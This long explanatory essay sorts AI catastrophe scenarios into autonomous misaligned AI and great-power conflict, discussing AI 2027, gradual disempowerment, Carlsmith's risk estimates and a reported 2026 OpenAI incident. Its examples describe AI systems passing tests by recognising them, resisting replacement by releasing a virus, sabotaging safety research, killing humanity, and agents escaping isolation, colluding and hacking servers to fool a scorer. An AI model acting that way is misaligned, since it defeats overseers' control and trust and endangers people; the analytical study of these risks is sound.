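# AI as an autonomous threat or as an instrument of great-power conflict: the "exterminating angel" and the "exterminating McGuffin"

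## The two scenarios and what their names mean

The "exterminating angel" and the "exterminating McGuffin" name two ways artificial intelligence could lead to billions of deaths. In the first, AI systems pursue their own aims and kill people in the process. In the second, governments do the killing, whether they are fighting over AI, using it to fight, or being misled by it. The press covered both scenarios in September 2026. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Two weeks later, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the tech world was too absorbed in imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger of war between nuclear powers.

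Two invented stories show the difference.

A company gives an AI system control of its drug research, with a budget and the authority to order work from outside laboratories. The company wanted a system that finds cures, but training produced one that finds them because doing so keeps it running. It behaves well in every test because it can tell when it is being tested. When the company schedules the system's replacement, the system arranges the release of an engineered virus that kills three billion people. No one at the company or in any government wanted this.

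In the other story, a government announces that its national AI project is months away from a system that could disarm any rival. The system in the project's data centres is only a fairly good programming assistant, but a second government believes the announcement. Its leaders expect to be unable to resist by next year, so they fire conventional missiles at the data centres. The first government cannot tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one in flight, and it launches nuclear missiles in response. Three billion people die, some in the exchange and more in the famines afterwards.

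The two scenarios have the same death toll but very little else in common. Better safety testing might have caught the drug-research system, but it would not have prevented the war, since the programming assistant never misbehaved. The virus would have spread just as well if all governments had been on good terms.

### The basic terms

In an autonomous-threat scenario (the "exterminating angel"), AI systems pursuing aims their operators did not intend kill or disempower humanity. In a human-conflict scenario (the "exterminating McGuffin"), governments cause the catastrophe, and AI is the prize they fight over, the weapon they use or the adviser that misleads them. Scenarios that require both a rivalry between states and an AI with unintended aims count as mixed.

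A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend. It can be misaligned without malice or much intelligence. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of an AI trained to pick strawberries that has learned to pick the nearest red object, so in a different field it also picks red peppers. That error is only a nuisance, but the autonomous-threat scenario also requires a system able to defeat the people who try to stop it. Most versions assume a superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

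A great power is a state able to wage major war against any other. In this debate, the great powers are mainly the United States and China.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The two invented stories have equal death tolls, but the virus story is probably an existential catastrophe and the war story may not be. After the war, some five billion survivors still run whatever is left, and they or their descendants could rebuild. After the virus, the system that released it is still operating and has a strong incentive to keep the survivors from switching it off.

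### Where the labels come from

"Exterminating angel" comes from the Bible by way of a film, and "McGuffin" is a term from the film trade. Neither label is standard in the study of AI risk.

In the Hebrew Bible, the destroying angel is a being whom God sends to kill. It kills 185,000 Assyrian soldiers in the Second Book of Kings, and in the Second Book of Samuel it nearly destroys Jerusalem before God calls it back. The Book of Revelation, also known as the Apocalypse, has an angel of the abyss named Abaddon, and the Latin Bible gives the name in Latin as *Exterminans*. The Spanish-born director Luis Buñuel used the phrase as the title of his 1962 film *El ángel exterminador*. A blog post, *The Exterminating Angel* (2015), reprints the passage of his autobiography in which he recalls hearing the title from the writer José Bergamín, who had wanted it for a play. Bergamín told him it came from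 the Apocalypse and was therefore in the public domain. According to TCM's *The Exterminating Angel*, Buñuel also associated the phrase with a Spanish cult of 1828 and a group of Mormons.

The name "exterminating angel" fits misaligned AI only loosely. In both cases, something inhuman and far stronger than its victims does the killing. But the angel of the Bible obeys God, who sends it and can recall it, whereas the drug-research system is dangerous because nobody can recall it.

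Buñuel's film fits even less well, because it has no angel. After dinner, a group of wealthy guests find that they cannot leave the drawing room, although nothing blocks the doorway. They soon break into the walls to reach the water pipes and demand their host's death. Criterion's *The Exterminating Angel*, a critical essay on the film, describes a trivial breach of etiquette that turns into the destruction of civilization, and compares the guests' paralysis to a failure of will. Someone who knew the label only from the film could reasonably think it described the human-conflict scenario, in which people could walk away from a deadly situation but somehow fail to.

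A MacGuffin, or McGuffin, is an object that drives a story's plot because the characters badly want it, though what it is hardly matters to the audience. The English screenwriter Angus MacPhail coined the word and Alfred Hitchcock made it famous. In Hitchcock's *The 39 Steps* (1935), the MacGuffin is a set of military secrets that spies are chasing. *The Maltese Falcon* is a closer match for the AI case, because people kill for a statuette they believe is jewelled and it turns out to be made of lead.

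### How much AI the second scenario needs

Taken strictly, then, the second label requires no powerful AI. It requires governments that believe in one and act on the belief.

In the late 1950s American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in nuclear missiles, and they expanded their own programme to close the "missile gap". By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead. Harvard International Review applies the case to AI and argues that the mere perception of a race is enough to make companies and governments cut corners. It mainly warns that hurried developers will build misaligned systems, but the reasoning applies equally to war.

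A simulated crisis supports the same conclusion. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a contest between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable power. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of the most advanced chip factories, had become more likely. The crisis began although neither team had AGI. An exercise with twelve people is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but it does show that the scenario is coherent.

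Several critics of the race argue that the prize is vague as well as distant. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* points out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the test at 100 billion dollars of profit. An article in Lawfare objects to the US government's AI Action Plan comparing the contest to the space race, because AI has no clear endpoint like planting a flag on the Moon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further, arguing that the whole story of a race with China may rest on misconceptions, which the tech industry has used to lobby for military partnerships and lighter regulation.

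In the McGuffin scenario, AI can still be valuable, though much less so than the governments fighting over it suppose, and one country can be ahead even if no lead is ever final. Most people who worry about AI and war have in mind a looser version, in which AI does speed up fighting or shift the balance of power. The strict version is useful mainly as a limiting case. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can dismiss most autonomous-threat scenarios, but not the possibility of a war between two governments that believe in it.

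### Prize, weapon and adviser

AI can play three roles for states, and each asks something different of the technology.

When AI is the prize, states fight over data centres, chip factories, or simply the lead in AI. They only need to believe AI is valuable for this to happen. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers on rivalry between the United States and China, considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race to build it, both of which come before any state has AGI.

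As a weapon, AI has to work at least to some degree, and in places it already does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites a series of virtual dogfights in 2020 in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, and drones that probably attacked retreating forces in Libya that year without human oversight. But what governments believe about AI's abilities also matters. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) notes that AI might help a state find and destroy missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A government that feared this, rightly or wrongly, would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI could therefore make a war more likely even if no AI systems were used in it.

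As an adviser, AI tells officers and leaders what is happening or what to do about it. It can fill this role without being competent, as long as people trust it, and a trusted adviser that is wrong is worse than one that everybody ignores. *Hemos estado a punto de comenzar una guerra mundial* (Jorge, 2026) recounts how, during the war with Iran, an alarming report about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated in the American military. The claim about the cargo was false and came from an AI.

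The two roles can overlap. In "Automated Warfare", one of the illustrative stories in the *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues, officials ask AI systems for advice on strategy and find the advice better than their own. Fearing a surprise attack that would leave no time to think, they reluctantly let the systems control retaliation too, and their rivals do the same. Then one system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. Machines launch every strike in this story, but it is still a human-conflict scenario by the definition above, because the faulty system is only pursuing the aim its operators gave it, to retaliate against attacks.

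### Older ways of sorting the risks

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people put AI to unethical ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both then affiliated with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, objected that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective for harms that arise because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. In their example, the interlocking railway timetables of 1914 forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped to turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "misuse"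 nor "accident" describes their part in the war.

Most human-conflict scenarios are structural in this sense, which is a reason to give them a separate label. But the contrast between angel and McGuffin also sorts catastrophes by their last step, who does the killing, and this can leave out earlier causes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example shows. When an Uber self-driving car caused a death in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Rivalry could likewise contribute to a catastrophe in which an autonomous AI does the killing.

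Hendrycks and colleagues use four categories in the *Overview*, each with a different kind of cause. Two of the categories roughly correspond to the two scenarios.

| Category | Kind of cause | Example | Place in the two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | A cult designs a pathogen with the help of AI | Outside it, unless the user is a government in a conflict |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Militaries automate retaliation because their rivals might | Human conflict, except for races between companies |
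| Organizational risks | Accidental | A laboratory leaks a dangerous model | Outside it, though a leak could start either scenario |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system passes its safety tests, then follows its own goal once shutting it down has become too costly | Autonomous threat |

The cult case has a precedent. Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to end the world, released a chemical agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A similar group with AI assistance is neither a misaligned system nor a great power, so a reader who thinks only in terms of angels and McGuffins will overlook it. Such a reader will also overlook a slower danger, listed under the AI race, in which competition favours selfish AI systems and they gradually displace humanity without a war or a massacre. The categories also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who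 accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 percent chance of losing a war. A resulting catastrophe could belong in both the second and fourth rows.

Negligence is harder to place in any of these schemes. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as saying that much of the risk, perhaps most, comes from catastrophes that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thinks "structural" is the term that suggests no particular person or organisation was at fault. If a company released a system that it had good reason to think unsafe, and the system killed people in pursuit of its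 own aims, that would be an autonomous-threat scenario, however much the company was to blame.

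## How to tell which kind of scenario you are looking at

Two questions sort most scenarios:

1. The aims question: would the catastrophe still happen if no AI pursued an aim its operators did not intend?
2. The rivalry question: would it still happen if no great power feared or fought another?

You can answer either question by removing that one thing from the story, leaving everything else the same, and working out what follows. "The catastrophe" means any disaster on about the same scale, however it happens. Nobody dies if you remove the unintended aims from the virus story or the rivalry from the missile story.

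| Still happens without unintended AI aims? | Still happens without great-power rivalry? | Kind of scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Human conflict | A government bombs a rival's data centres and starts a nuclear war |
| No | Yes | Autonomous threat | A drug-research system releases a virus to avoid replacement |
| No | No | Mixed | A government keeps using an AI it distrusts, for fear of falling behind, and the AI kills people |
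| Yes | Yes | Something else | A small group makes a pathogen with the help of an obedient AI |

The last row covers scenarios that don't fit the other rows, and it may hold a large share of the risk. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide the risk among five named scenarios and "other". The median answer gave "other" 20 percent, though the researchers' median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7. This row includes Martin's "21st Century Visigoths", a story in which AI puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of millions of people.

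Martin also has a sorting procedure, a tree of yes/no questions about outcomes. It first excludes every takeover by a misaligned AI. The remaining questions are whether humans go extinct, whether weapons killed them, and whether the weapons were used in a war. This works for a catalogue of disasters that humans cause. But if fear of a rival leads a government to trust a treacherous AI, the procedure excludes the scenario at the first step and doesn't record the part that rivalry played.

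### A war in which every AI obeys

In Martin's "60 Second War", the United States and China compete over Taiwan and artificial general intelligence, and both use AI to help build new weapons. China invades Taiwan. The war ends almost at once, but drone swarms, engineered diseases, cyberattacks and advanced nuclear weapons do more damage than a nuclear war would have, and may leave the Earth uninhabitable.

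Martin leaves out any catastrophe in which AI works directly against its operators' decisions, so the answer to the aims question is yes. The answer to the rivalry question is no, because without the contest there would be no arms race or invasion. This is therefore a human-conflict scenario, and it would still be one if the war had begun with a preventive attack by a side that expected to be weaker later.

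This scenario is not an autonomous threat, even though AI raises the stakes, designs the weapons and flies the drones. Making the AI more obedient would not have helped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that following instructions correctly cannot prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which branch from one decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI when they published the story in April 2025, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

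In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. Its resulting goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it has learned to look trustworthy.

In September 2027 the company finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when its overseers add random noise to the model, which suggests it has been using part of its ability for sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to its weaker predecessor. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes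 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Each country puts its AI to work on a vast military build-up. In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a single new system. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it actually serves the old AIs' aims. In mid-2030 it finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

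Without the unintended aims, nobody releases those weapons. The arms race might still have ended in an equally deadly war fought with obedient AI, since the Pentagon had drawn up plans to attack Chinese data centres and Chinese hawks were urging action against Taiwan. But nothing in the story makes such a war likely, so the answer to the aims question is "probably not".

The answer to the rivalry question is also no. Those who wanted to keep Agent-4 running argued that the evidence against it was weak and that the Chinese company was close behind. If one vote had gone the other way, the committee would have tied. AI 2027's own summary says that China's closeness pressures the United States to press forward despite the warning signs. Because both answers are no, the race ending is a mixed scenario.

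The slowdown ending starts with the same untrustworthy system and the same rival. As TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises it, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow, which makes it possible to catch misalignment as it emerges. The American superintelligence ends up obedient. China's is misaligned but weaker, and the United States buys its cooperation with resources in space. The rivalry lasts until that deal, and humanity survives. The forecasters chose this ending, so it is evidence of how they think the causes fit together, not of what would happen.

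The race ending also shows that the effect of ending the rivalry depends on when it ends. The two governments make peace in 2029, but it does them no good, because December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Anyone who asks what an end to the rivalry would have changed has to imagine it happening before the decisions that mattered, which here means before the committee's vote.

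The answer also depends on whether something else could have replaced the rivalry. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the same group's follow-up to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind it. Under that pressure, it might keep using Agent-4 even if China had no AI programme. The answer to the rivalry question would then be yes, and the scenario would move to the autonomous-threat row. In the original story, the other American companies are three to nine months behind, so domestic competition is less able to replace the Chinese threat as a reason to keep using Agent-4. This matters for policy because a treaty with China would do much less good in the follow-up than in the original.

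A scenario can be classified this way even if it is unlikely. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He worries more about ordinary organisations and politics, such as leaders who expect too much of military AI and stumble into long wars. Someone who agrees with him can still classify *AI 2027* as mixed and the wars he fears as human conflict.

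### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a plotting AI nor a war. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

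AI could end that dependence. If it does most work better and more cheaply, employers stop paying people to do it. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some oil-funded states. Automating the police removes the risk that officers will refuse orders. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that do not, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

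The obvious remedies may backfire. If the state pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, it gains power over people who have just lost their means of influencing it. Eventually, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looks extremely rich.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can occur while each AI system successfully follows the goals it was given, so the answer to the aims question is yes. The answer to the rivalry question is probably yes as well. Competition between states is one of the pressures, but without it firms would still compete and governments would still want cheaper administration and tighter control. The test therefore puts gradual disempowerment in the last row with the small group with a pathogen, although the two scenarios have little in common.

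Both answers are open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems, and an economy run by AI for ends that no human chose looks much like one enormous system with unintended aims. Someone who counts that economy as an AI will answer "no" to the question about aims. It seems better to ask the question only about individual systems that have operators, because the remedies differ. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

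Any country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence risks falling behind countries that do not, so restraint needs international coordination. Peace between the great powers would leave most of the pressure in place, but it would make coordination easier. Whether the catastrophe "still happens" without rivalry depends on whether governments would then coordinate.

Gradual loss of control also has no single moment at which the catastrophe happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. For a process like this, it makes more sense to ask how much slower or less complete it would be without each cause. It could also turn into a different kind of catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance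 that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out through effects such as pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. The process might also never get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Where the test goes wrong

Suppose the virus and the nuclear war from the two invented stories happen in the same week, and either alone would have killed three billion people. The war would still kill them without the misaligned system, and the virus would still kill them without the rivalry. The answer to both questions is therefore yes, which puts the case under "something else" in the table, even though both causes the table is meant to detect are present.

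We can fix this by also asking, whenever both answers are yes, whether the catastrophe would still happen if both causes were removed at once. The double disaster would not happen, but the small group with the pathogen would still kill just as many people.

Philosophers call the double disaster overdetermined. A less tidy version is common in politics, where another cause would take over if the first were removed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off. If the answer to the test is repeatedly "yes" because someone else would have done the same thing, the conditions that created the risk need attention.

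Careless orders cause a different problem. If a general tells an AI system to make sure the enemy cannot launch a surprise attack, the system might disable the enemy's early-warning satellites. The enemy might then mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike and fire. The general never meant to blind the enemy, but the order did not rule it out, so it is unclear whether the AI pursued an aim its operator did not intend.

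It helps to imagine showing the general the plan beforehand. If the general would have approved it, the system did what its operator wanted, and the disaster is a human one. If the general would have been horrified, the next step is to ask whether the system would have obeyed an order to stop. If so, it was badly instructed, but if it would have carried on or hidden what it was doing, it had an aim of its own. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a system that would have stopped but acted too fast for anyone to tell it to, and recording these as unclear is more honest than forcing them into a category.

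An AI that makes an error with no aim behind it, like the faulty system in "Automated Warfare", is not an autonomous threat. In Martin's "Catalytic Conflict", a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and raises a false alarm, and NATO launches a pre-emptive strike. The answer to the aims question is yes, because the monitor had no unintended aim to remove. The war therefore belongs under human conflict, even though a working system would have prevented it. A war that began with a false report like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo would belong there too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also lists mistakes separately from misalignment, alongside misuse and structural risks.

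A malfunctioning system can look like one that is pursuing a goal. One way to tell them apart is to see what happens after a repair. False alarms caused by a faulty sensor stop when engineers fix it, but a system pursuing a goal will tend to find another way to reach it. A monitor trained with much heavier penalties for missed attacks than for false alarms would fall between these two cases, because it would consistently exaggerate threats without planning anything.

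### Whether the distinction is idle

Sorting scenarios may seem pointless if most serious ones are mixed. Rivalry makes governments careless, so they deploy dangerous AI, which gives them new reasons to fear each other. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the risks into AI-driven, AI-enabled and sociotechnical, but say that these categories overlap.

A scenario is mixed only if the disaster needs both an autonomous AI and great-power rivalry, and many stories include both without needing both. A company might hurry a drug-research system into use partly because of foreign competition. If it would have hurried anyway, for profit, then rivalry is at most a risk factor, meaning that it makes the disaster more likely but isn't necessary for it. Forecasts are rarely certain enough for a yes or no, so it is more practical to ask how much less likely the disaster would be without each cause.

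A truly mixed scenario can be stopped in two places. In *AI 2027*, the safety team could have won the vote, or the president could have accepted China's offer while people still had some control. To illustrate how much this matters with made-up numbers, suppose safety research has a 50 percent chance of removing the unintended aims, diplomacy has a 50 percent chance of removing the rivalry, and the two succeed or fail independently.

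| What the disaster needs | Chance that it still happens |
|---|---|
| Unintended aims and rivalry (mixed) | 25 percent |
| Unintended aims only | 50 percent |
| Rivalry only | 50 percent |
| Either one (overdetermined) | 75 percent |

With the same two programmes and the same odds, the disaster is three times as likely in the last row as in the first. In the two middle rows, one of the programmes does nothing to prevent it. Calling every scenario "mixed" hides these differences.

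The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a race leaves less time for safety research. When diplomacy fails, the research is more likely to fail too, so the true figure for a mixed scenario would be above 25 percent. A company can work on its own system's aims, but it can't end a rivalry between governments without them. Google DeepMind's paper concedes that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish very much.

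Preventing one disaster can also make another more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but other pathways still need checking. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that does what people want can also serve people who want to cause harm. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the superintelligence obeys a small committee, and the forecasters warn in their summary that such a group could use it to seize total power. That catastrophe would need neither unintended aims nor a foreign enemy, so it would belong in the table's last row.

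## Judging the case that AI itself would destroy humanity

A scenario can be easy to classify and still be very unlikely. The argument that AI itself would destroy humanity comes in many versions, and most of them need five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that plan and act over long periods.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that differ from the ones their developers intended.
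3. Most aims give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Such systems could become able to overpower humanity.
5. Some of them would.

The third premise separates this danger from ordinary accidents. A system that aims to find cures can't find any while it is switched off, and it will find more with extra computers and money. The same goes for a system that aims to win chess games or raise a company's profits. Any of them could have a reason to seek power even though nobody trained it to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

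The fourth and fifth premises are separate because a system might be able to overpower humanity but never have reason to, or might try and fail. Carlsmith finds a popular comparison with chimpanzees, which overlooks this distinction, suggestive but weak. The argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so cleverer machines would control the fate of humans. But chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people have a good deal of say in how they train AI.

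### The strong form

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, holds that all five premises are very likely true if developers carry on as they are. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, and that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, with lethal results. MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

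The evidence for the first of those steps comes partly from the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds physical reasons to expect the same elsewhere. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow.

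Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public work, made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main argument for the wrong-goals step is that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody writes its aims or can reliably read them. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so left people with a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste without providing calories. They argue that an AI trained to behave well would similarly acquire aims that lead to good behaviour during training, but not once it has more options.

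Go is decent evidence that AI can surpass human ability, at least for tasks with a clear score. The comparison with evolution supports a weaker claim than MIRI needs. It shows that a training process can produce aims that nobody would have predicted from what the process rewarded, such as the human sweet tooth. But nobody was checking early humans for such aims and retraining them, whereas AI developers do examine and retrain their systems. How well this works is an empirical question, and much of the newer evidence bears on it.

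### A probability on each step

Carlsmith breaks the argument down differently and assigns a probability to each part. He considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability or a single AI that dominates the world.

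Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
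| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the 5 percent figure in 2021 and raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent a year later.

The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is larger than it may look, because the world could recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Hurricane Katrina cost about a sixth of that, and one estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion.

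Changing one premise at a time shows where the answer comes from.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Such systems are certain to become possible | 7.9% |
| They are certain to become possible and there are certain to be strong incentives | 9.9% |
| The chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 80%, up from 40% | 10.3% |
| The chance that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power is 10%, down from 40% | 1.3% |

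These calculations change only one belief at a time, but people rarely change their minds that way. Someone who decides that safe systems are very hard to build will probably also expect more failures and less success in containing them. If that person raises the third premise to 80 percent, the fourth to 80 and the fifth to 60, the combined probability is 19 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

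Some critics think the method itself makes the risk look small. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and the hesitation compounds. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each of six premises ends up only 74 percent sure of the conclusion, and to be 90 percent sure of it, they would need to average more than 98 percent on the premises. The reviewer in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* complains that the report is framed around how humanity might fall into a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly worries that several different routes to disaster may be a more natural picture than one long chain. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about the report, points out that a 5 percent chance of disaster means 95 percent confidence that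 there won't be one, which the commenter thought was an awful lot.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. He calls his figure a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he replies that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things it requires to be true. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. That is a weak check because, as he says himself, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

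These numbers are useful for finding out what two people disagree about, though nobody should treat them as measurements. MIRI and a reader who puts the risk at 1 percent may agree that companies will build powerful agents. Their disagreement may be almost entirely about how hard it is to give those agents the right aims and whether people could correct a failure in time.

### The agents that left their test environments

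In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent, meaning a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the controls, shared discoveries through an unauthorised channel, and entered the computer systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

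Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the channel in a single week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had found a way to get the right answers without solving the tasks, but they then spent days looking for ways to stop the automatic scorer from detecting this. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

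The tasks encouraged this. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The fear about the scorer was also mistaken, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had reached its answer. Breaking into another company's servers therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

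People drew very different conclusions from this. Observers told Booth it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. A day after the disclosure, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Woodward said the agent had cheated to do what it was asked and had "not gone rogue". Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, took the incident as a sign that a superintelligent AI would have aspirations of its own and owe no loyalty to its makers.

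Klare's inference goes too far. An unintended action in pursuit of an assigned task doesn't show that the system has an aim of its own. Similarly, an employee who forges receipts to meet a sales target is dishonest, but the forgery doesn't show a plot to take over the firm. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test, and the independent findings fit that description.

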